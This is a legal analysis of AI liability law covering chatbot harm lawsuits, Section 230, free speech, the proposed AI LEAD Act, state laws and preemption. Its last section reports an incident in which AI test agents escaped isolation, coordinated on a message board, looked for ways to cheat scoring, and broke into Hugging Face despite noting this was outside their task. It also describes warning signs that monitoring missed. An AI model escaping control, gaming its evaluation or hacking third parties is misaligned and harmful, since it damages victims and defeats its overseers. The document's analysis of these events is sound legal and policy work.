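Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a forum is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post.

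Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information at issue. An AI developer could argue that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request, but the claimant would reply that the model composed the harmful answer. Section 230 also may not apply to claims about how a company designed its own product. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a camera filter that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash.

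As with the PLD's exclusion of information, the claimant has a stronger case when a model writes its own answer than when it accurately quotes a web page. A claim about a character that one user writes and another talks to falls between the two. According to Garcia's complaint, users could supply a character's name and description, but its replies came mainly from the company's programming and training data.

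Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Judge Conway did not discuss Section 230 in the *Garcia* order, so that case is not an example.

### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. It compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In 1988, a California appeals court dismissed one such suit, brought by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

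Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had listed similarities to games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool selects which posts a platform removes.

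FIRE calls this analysis cursory, and AEI, a conservative think tank, also criticises the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The critics are right that the question deserves more attention, because readers can learn from or be persuaded by a text that no person composed, and a government that could freely censor chatbots could keep many ideas from the public.

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, its developer can still be liable for some of it. In 1997, a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The comparison with music is also incomplete because a chatbot, unlike a recorded song, responds to an individual user, who may already have told it about suicidal thoughts.

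Claims about design are the easiest to defend against a First Amendment objection, because an age check restricts speech much less than a rule about what a chatbot may say to adults about death. The issue has since come up in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

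### Misuse and causation

OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit by arguing that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death. The company cited its terms of use, which prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

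Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms may therefore weaken a misuse defense, since prohibiting teenagers from discussing self-harm suggests that the company foresaw they might do so. A California jury that found ChatGPT defective could still reduce the award for foreseeable misuse, because the state's courts divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user even under strict liability.

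Causation may be harder for the families to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Families can argue that the traditional rule should not protect a company accused of leaving out safeguards against suicide.

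Plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot was a cause of the harm, and transcripts alone may not be enough. Sewell Setzer's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had attributed his problems to social media. In the Habib case, the family's lawyers say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death. Such a finding would weaken the most obvious alternative explanations but would not prove that ChatGPT caused the death. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a transcript in which the user expresses doubts and the chatbot argues against seeking help.

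When a user attacks someone else, the developer can also argue that it could not have predicted a stranger's crime. OpenAI makes this argument in the Florida State case and also denies that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument would be weaker in the Canadian case if the families can prove that the company knew about the shooter's conversations and chose not to contact the police.

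### Financial losses and damaged data

Almost all of these private suits involve death, injury or illness. When an AI product causes only financial loss, the economic loss rule usually bars a product liability claim, even if the design was defective.

The rule also covers damage to the product itself. In 1986, the Supreme Court held that companies operating oil tankers could not sue under product liability over defective turbines that powered the ships and had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that the contract governs when a product merely fails to work. If the product damages other property, the owner can sue under product liability. In a later case, the Court treated equipment that a ship's first owner had added as other property.

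An AI agent that corrupts its own settings has, like the turbines, damaged only itself. An agent that deletes a customer's files has damaged something the customer added, but this matters only if the law treats data as property that a product can damage. US courts have disagreed about this, mainly in insurance cases. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of data and computer functions as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court decided that data was not tangible property. American law does not automatically exclude business data, as the PLD does, so a company could at least argue that an agent that wiped its database had damaged its property.

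When a loss is purely financial and the victim has no contract with the developer, the result can depend on the state. Florida's highest court held in 2013 that the economic loss rule applies only to product liability, so it does not block an ordinary negligence claim, though the claimant must still show that the developer owed them a duty. California's highest court was stricter in 2019, rejecting negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. If a faulty model update shut down thousands of online shops, their owners in California would probably face the same obstacle.

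## US proposals for software and AI liability

US courts have mostly let contracts written by vendors determine who bears the financial losses from bad software. In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration proposed a law to change that. The law would have made companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions to secure their software, and it would have prevented vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability. The administration wanted responsibility to fall on the companies best able to prevent harm, rather than on their customers or the volunteers who write open-source components.

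### How a safe harbour works

The strategy combined liability with a safe harbour, which protects a company that can show it followed approved practices. Suppose criminals use a flaw in a payroll program to steal a customer's wage fund, and the customer sues the vendor. The vendor wins if its records show that it met the approved standard for reviewing and testing code and promptly fixing reported flaws, even though a flaw in its program allowed the theft. Without that protection, the vendor may still win, because the customer must prove that the vendor was careless.

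The administration planned to draw the approved practices from existing guidance such as the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST. In 2024, NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which covers practices including checking training data and protecting model weights. A safe harbour based on the framework could therefore have extended to model developers.

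Since 2018, Ohio has had a narrower safe harbour that gives businesses following a recognised security framework a defence to tort claims over a data breach. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) applies the same approach to AI agents, with liability as the "stick" and immunity in return for audits and disclosure as the "carrot".

Once a vendor qualifies for protection, the threat of liability no longer gives it a reason to do more. For example, it could skip another $500,000 of testing that would save customers $3 million, and it would not be liable for their losses.

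### The debate over the standard of care

The strategy did not settle what a company would have to do to avoid liability.

Process rules would base liability on how a company develops its software. Compliance is easy to document, and the rules suit a safe harbour because a vendor can know before release whether it qualifies. But a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous product. NIST's framework is also written in general terms and was not meant as a checklist, so two experts could disagree about whether a vendor had followed it.

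A list of banned flaws would apply to the product itself, and might include default passwords shared by every copy or well-known coding errors that let an attacker send commands to a database. A court could find such a flaw by examining the program, without reconstructing years of the developer's procedures. But the list would cover only flaws that somebody has already described. For prompt injection, it would have to ban particular designs, such as agents that pay unknown accounts without approval, rather than every model that can be manipulated.

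Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, without needing a set list of practices, and could find that common practice fell short. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. This flexibility makes the result hard to predict, and each side needs expensive experts.

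In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), the legal scholar Jim Dempsey proposed combining three approaches. A list of known flaws would set the minimum standard, courts would judge other flaws case by case, and companies with demanding development processes would get a safe harbour. This seems the most practical design because it uses each approach where it works best, but someone would still have to keep the list and the process standard up to date.

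Software companies objected that no one can write complex programs without vulnerabilities, and that customers often cause breaches by failing to install updates. They also warned that liability would move money from engineers to lawyers and harm small firms most. The strategy had partly answered the first objection by accepting that even the best security programmes cannot prevent all vulnerabilities. A customer's failure to update is a reason to reduce compensation in that case, but it hardly justifies exempting vendors from liability altogether.

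The Biden administration consulted legal scholars but never sent Congress a liability bill. Instead, it used the government's buying power, requiring vendors that sold software to federal agencies to sign a form attesting to secure development practices. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to draft rules that would also require evidence of those practices. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026, his budget office also dropped the government-wide requirement for the form and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

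### What the AI LEAD Act would cover

The AI LEAD Act covers unsafe AI in general, whether or not the problem involves security, and has no safe harbour. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces parts of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators.

The U.S. Senate bill would settle the dispute over whether AI is a product by defining every AI system as one, whether users download it or reach it through a browser. The bill defines an AI system as any software, data system or tool that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, using machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods". This definition seems broad enough to include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

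The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, training, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". If a chatbot learned to flatter its users, the developer could not avoid a design claim by arguing that nobody had intended this. The sponsors state in the findings that the bill works "without implicating expressive speech", but a developer could still raise a First Amendment defense even if Congress enacted that finding.

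The list of harms is much broader than the PLD's. It includes death, injury and damage to other property, but also financial injury, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Someone who paid a tax penalty because of a chatbot's wrong answer could therefore claim, whereas today the economic loss rule would usually block a product liability claim. The list also includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". It is unclear whether the "highly offensive" condition also applies to emotional distress.

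### The four grounds of liability

A claimant would have to prove at least one of the following, and that it caused the harm:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- when sold or distributed, the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

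In a design defect claim, the claimant must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, much as the Restatement (Third) requires. The claimant does not need to propose an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A companion app for children that encouraged self-harm might qualify.

A developer is liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge at the time. It does not have to warn of risks that are obvious to an ordinary user. If the user is under 18, the court must presume that the risk was not obvious, so a developer could not simply argue that everyone knows chatbots are not people.

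If a company advertises that its shopping agent never spends money without approval, and the agent empties a customer's account without asking, the customer does not have to prove carelessness or suggest a safer design to hold the company liable for the broken promise. This ground for liability could be useful against makers of agents, who tend to advertise how much their products can do unsupervised, though a cautious company could avoid it by promising less.

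The developer is strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, even if it "exercised all possible care". It is also liable to people who never bought anything from it, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. It is not liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

The bill is unclear about whether a strict liability claim also requires proof of an alternative design. The requirement applies to claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", a strict liability term, but the clause cross-references the ground based on reasonable care. If the cross-reference is correct, a claimant could avoid the requirement by relying on strict liability, and courts would have to develop another test for a dangerous design. If it is a mistake, design claims would be little easier to win than they are now in states that follow the Restatement. Congress would need to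 fix this before passing the bill, because it affects the central question in most chatbot cases.

### Proof from an accident or a broken safety rule

In some cases a claimant would not have to identify the defect. Suppose an agent that should pay 40 invoices pays one of them 400 times. A court could infer a defect if this is the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause and other causes were not solely responsible. The second condition may help victims of prompt injection, because the agent's tendency to follow the attacker's message can be a cause of the loss along with the message itself.

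The inference is weaker than the PLD's presumption for obvious malfunctions because a US court "may" draw it, whereas an EU court must apply the presumption. The inference would also do little to help someone who received a plausible but wrong answer, since models make such mistakes even when nothing has malfunctioned.

If a system violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. The developer cannot rebut this finding, whereas under the EU's PLD it could. Compliance counts in the developer's favour but does not guarantee that it wins.

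The bill does not limit the clause to federal law, so it could have an effect even though there are few federal AI safety rules for developers to break. For example, California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A family might argue that a chatbot without one was automatically defective, at least for users in California.

The bill applies these rules, like the alternative design requirement, to negligent design claims, and it has a similar rule on safety laws for warnings. On a literal reading, a claimant who relied only on strict liability could not use them.

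### Companies that use someone else's model

The bill calls a person who uses or operates an AI system a deployer. In the earlier example, the hotel chain that rents a model for its booking assistant is a deployer. It would not be liable merely for using the model as the developer intended. It would become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

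A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes the system's purpose, function or design. Developers of open-weight models know that people will fine-tune the weights and that some will remove the safety training. If a court held that the developer had anticipated this, the person who removed the safeguards might not be liable as a modifier, and the original developer could no longer blame the modification. The bill has no exemption for free or open-source models, and its strict liability applies to products that a developer distributes as well as those it sells.

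The hotel chain would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. It could then try to recover what it had paid. If the developer was in court and able to pay, a judge would have to dismiss the case against the chain unless the chain itself had done something wrong. American companies that build on foreign models would so have a reason to check whether the developer could pay a judgment.

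The wording is contradictory if both companies contributed to the harm. Each is "jointly and severally liable", which normally means a victim can collect the full amount from either, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If the hotel chain caused 20% of a $100,000 loss and the developer went bankrupt, the victim could receive $100,000 under the first phrase but only $20,000 under the second.

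A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there. The Attorney General would publish a register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one from offering its system. Such an order could work against a company that sells subscriptions, because the court can make it close American accounts, but it would do little about model weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

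### Who could sue, and under which law

Under the bill, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue in federal court, but companies probably could not. The clause that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, although the bill defines a claimant as "any person", which includes companies, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant a human being. If courts read this bill the same way, a firm whose database an agent had wiped would still have to rely on its contract and state law.

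The bill would let winning claimants recover reasonable legal costs, including lawyers' fees. This may matter as much as the rules on defects, because it would make more small claims worth bringing. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or reasonably could have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a child, this period would not start until the age of 18. Unlike the PLD, the bill sets no final deadline for claims. It would also limit contract terms that waive these rights.

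The bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees potential due process and fairness problems with this. The concern is reasonable where the bill creates liability for losses that nobody could recover before, but weaker where it repeats duties that state negligence law already imposed.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. California claimants could presumably still rely on the state's rule requiring a manufacturer to justify its design. For them, the bill would mainly settle whether AI is a product and allow claims for financial loss.

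### The AI LEAD Act's prospects

The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin and Hawley introduced it, and its status was still "introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, so any new version will need another lead Democrat.

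Durbin argued that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. In the bill's findings, the sponsors argue that unpredictable liability harms industry, particularly small businesses, as well as victims. This is a fair point, given how much current law varies between states.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The argument has some force because the bill's definition covers ordinary software, its liability extends to financial and emotional harm, and it makes no allowance for small or unpaid developers. A student who publishes a free betting model could face claims from strangers who lost money, though the claimants would still have to prove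 carelessness, a broken promise or a defect. Congress could narrow the definition or exempt non-commercial developers, as the EU did, and still keep the bill's main idea.

### The Senate's response to attacks by AI agents

The debate widened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July 2026. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, could apply to a company when the "actor" was an autonomous agent.

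On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on the subject. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he called AI agents a product and argued that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

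The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the bill had been introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, referred only to an announcement.

The bill would amend the hacking law, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

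Before the announcement, Hawley had described liability for "reckless" design, which would require a developer to have consciously ignored a serious risk. The "should have known" standard for developers is closer to negligence, which is a normal basis for compensation but a low threshold for a crime, particularly since the developer of almost any capable coding agent should know that it can hack. Most prosecutions would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

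Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws might be hard to use because they often require proof of intent and were written for human offenders. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He also proposed letting consumers sue under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

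Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The White House had also chosen a softer approach, announcing the day before the hearing that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". A victim cannot sue for breach of a moral commitment, though a company that publicly broke one might face a claim that it had deceived consumers.

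A week later, Trahan published her draft CLAIM Act, which Wu describes as clarifying developers' liability for harm their agents cause. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What the states have done

California has gone further than Congress. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the hotel chain's assistant emails guest records to a thief, neither the chain nor the model's developer can escape liability by claiming that the assistant acted on its own.

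AB 316 does not make either company liable. The guests must still prove their claims, and the companies may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else's carelessness. A developer could therefore make much of the argument the law forbids by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. The law is still useful because it keeps the case focused on the people who built and used the system.

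Another California law that took effect at the same time, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. They do not have to prove that the chatbot is a product.

Other proposals would have changed the liability standard. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, apparently a Florida proposal, would base liability on practical control so that developers could not easily shift responsibility to users, according to Forkast.

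Some bills instead offer developers protection from liability. As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. If certification only creates a presumption of reasonable care, an injured person can use evidence that the certifier overlooked a danger to rebut it, but if certification is a complete defence, they lose however strong that evidence is.

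A presumption is the safer choice, since developers would choose and pay their certifiers and might prefer lenient ones. A certificate would also need to expire when the model changed substantially. Otherwise, a developer could get a cautious model certified and later rely on that certificate for a more dangerous one.

Under a 2025 Texas law, only the state's attorney general can enforce its AI rules, and a company can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through its own testing or substantially followed NIST's guidance on AI risks. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some claims over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The professionals would then bear more of the risk, which is reasonable when they can check the output but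 less so when even a careful doctor would miss the error.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration want a single national standard in place of differing state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again to block state enforcement in November. That attempt also failed.

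Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

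Lawsuits can pressure a state into changing an AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 law required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect against discrimination, and presumed that developers who followed its rules had met that duty. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on notices.

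The bills in Congress differ in how much state law they would displace:

- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and override certain state rules. It would also let states offer greater protection, and its exception for general state law may leave considerable room for consumer claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
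- The Great American AI Act, a June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Many observers thought it unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.
- A Senate draft from September would combine a duty of care with an override of state AI laws and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
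- The FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law, which most naturally includes negligence and product liability, so the families suing OpenAI could continue their cases. AB 316 would probably survive too, because a rule about defences falls outside the three areas. A state law that required audits would be at risk, but one that rewarded developers for obtaining a certificate might not be, since it imposes no obligation.

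On 19 November, Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum instead, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely to advance there, but Trump could still veto it.

### The main models compared

The 2023 strategy never became a bill, so its column shows the plan's outline. The AI LEAD Act column follows the text as introduced.

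| | AI LEAD Act | Safe-harbour regime (2023 strategy) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable care in design and warnings; strict liability for broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products | Reasonable precautions in securing software | Strict liability for products that lack the safety people may expect |
| What the claimant proves | One of the four grounds, harm and causation; usually a safer alternative in negligent design claims | Carelessness, loss and causation, unless the vendor proves that it qualifies for protection | Defect, damage and causation |
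| Help with proof | Courts may infer a defect from an accident; breaking a safety law makes the product defective | Not specified | Court-ordered disclosure and rebuttable presumptions |
| Effect of following safety rules | Helps the developer but is not a complete defence | Protects the vendor from liability | Helps the manufacturer but is not a complete defence |
| Losses | Injury, other property, financial loss, reputation and emotional distress, probably for individuals only | Left to Congress | Individuals' injuries, including recognised psychological harm, and damage to non-professional property and data; no pure economic loss |

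## Attacks by AI agents on third parties, and models that were never sold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face had neither bought nor used the agents, and OpenAI had never released the main model behind them. The CRA and product liability law both apply to products that someone supplies, so a victim in this position has fewer claims than a customer would.

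### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. They looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. Some joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

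An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same title. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company did not intend to release the research model. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it includes for customers, to measure what the models could do.

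The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed the police. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its platform. Its known losses are therefore mostly the cost of investigation and repair.

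### Why EU law offers the victim little

The CRA does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and the law's reporting duty began two months after the attack. If the same attack happened today, other companies might have to report it. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a software installation tool that OpenAI had obtained from another company. The maker of such a tool must report a flaw that it knows a "malicious actor" has exploited. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack is a malicious actor. The term seems to mean a person with bad intentions, but the tool's other customers face the same danger whatever the intruder intended.

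OpenAI might also have to report the attack if it endangered a product OpenAI sells. Under the CRA's preamble, an incident can be severe if it affects a manufacturer's development processes in a way that increases the risk to users. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a regulator would ask whether anyone could have used that cluster to tamper with OpenAI's apps. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect its products' functionality would help its case but would not settle whether users had been at greater risk.

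The 24-hour deadline would then depend on when OpenAI became aware of the incident, and the accounts conflict. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company.

The PLD came too late for this attack as well, but a future victim could argue that an untested part of the directive covers internal models. The directive applies to products that a company has placed on the market or "put into service". A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. If a developer runs an unreleased model in an Irish data centre and its engineers use the model every day to write the company's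 software, the model has been put into service on almost any reading.

Testing is harder to classify. The developer would say that a test is part of making a product, not a use of it. The victim could reply that the AI Act defines putting into service as supply for first use "for its intended purpose", while the PLD's definition has no such condition. A commercial test in the EU might therefore count as putting into service under the PLD.

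Even then, Hugging Face could not recover its losses under the directive, because it is a company. A private individual could claim if the agents had destroyed personal files stored on the platform, rather than only copying them, since the directive does not require the victim to have dealt with the manufacturer.

### US claims by a bystander

In the United States, a victim can claim under strict liability without having bought or used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's highest court let the occupants of one car sue the maker of another car that had allegedly swerved into them because of a defect. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who have a chance to inspect a product or choose a better one.

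The lack of a sale is the larger obstacle. The Restatement (Third) imposes product liability on businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. If a carmaker's engineers hit a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian would normally sue for careless driving or careless testing, because the carmaker has not distributed the prototype to anyone. OpenAI had not distributed its research model either.

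A claimant could also base an argument on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already supplying it to customers. According to OpenAI, agents using this model copied some private test data into a public dataset. But OpenAI could reply that customers received a different product, with safeguards that the test version lacked. The claimant would also find it hard to show how much of the repair bill resulted from this model's share of the activity, which was about 5%.

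Negligence does not depend on a sale, and OpenAI's own account contains useful evidence for a claimant. An internal team had noticed the message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already used such monitoring elsewhere but had not applied it to these tests.

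These are OpenAI's findings, and METR's investigators did not check them because their work did not cover how effective the safeguards were. The evidence is still strong, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have prevented an attack. OpenAI could respond that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got past it by exploiting flaws nobody knew about.

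Hugging Face would also have to overcome the economic loss rule. It could argue that the agents damaged its machines and data, but a court might treat forensic bills and staff time as purely financial losses.

California's computer access law fits the losses better because it lets the owner of a computer system recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it, but only if the intruder acted "knowingly". California's AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a claimant would still have to show that the company had the required knowledge.

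That issue is central to a suit that *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) described in September. The plaintiff, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group accuses the company of failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control. The June alert only partly supports this allegation, because staff who misjudge an alert may be careless without knowing that a break-in will follow.

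The group does not own the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private suits by those who have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The group is seeking an injunction, which would not cover Hugging Face's costs.

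### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Fifteen other states had demanded answers from the company in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the models "products" in passing but makes no product liability claim. It relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which requires a sale or a defect.

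**Public nuisance** is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. In California, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, so the state has to show more than harm to Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites.

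OpenAI could argue that these were separate intrusions into private systems, not an interference with a public right. The number of incidents makes that argument less convincing, because a company that repeatedly lets agents act unchecked on the internet endangers people it cannot identify in advance. OpenAI could also say that it has already corrected the problem, which would leave a court with less to order.

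Public nuisance claims over products are controversial. A California appeals court held paint makers responsible in 2017 for promoting the use of lead paint inside homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids, partly because it thought product liability law should govern the sale of lawful products. That objection is much weaker here, since OpenAI itself was running the agents and had sold nothing to the victims.

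**Unfair competition** covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but that its safeguards were inadequate and it missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove deception, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any customer relied on them. This claim would be weaker against a company that had promised nothing about its testing, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

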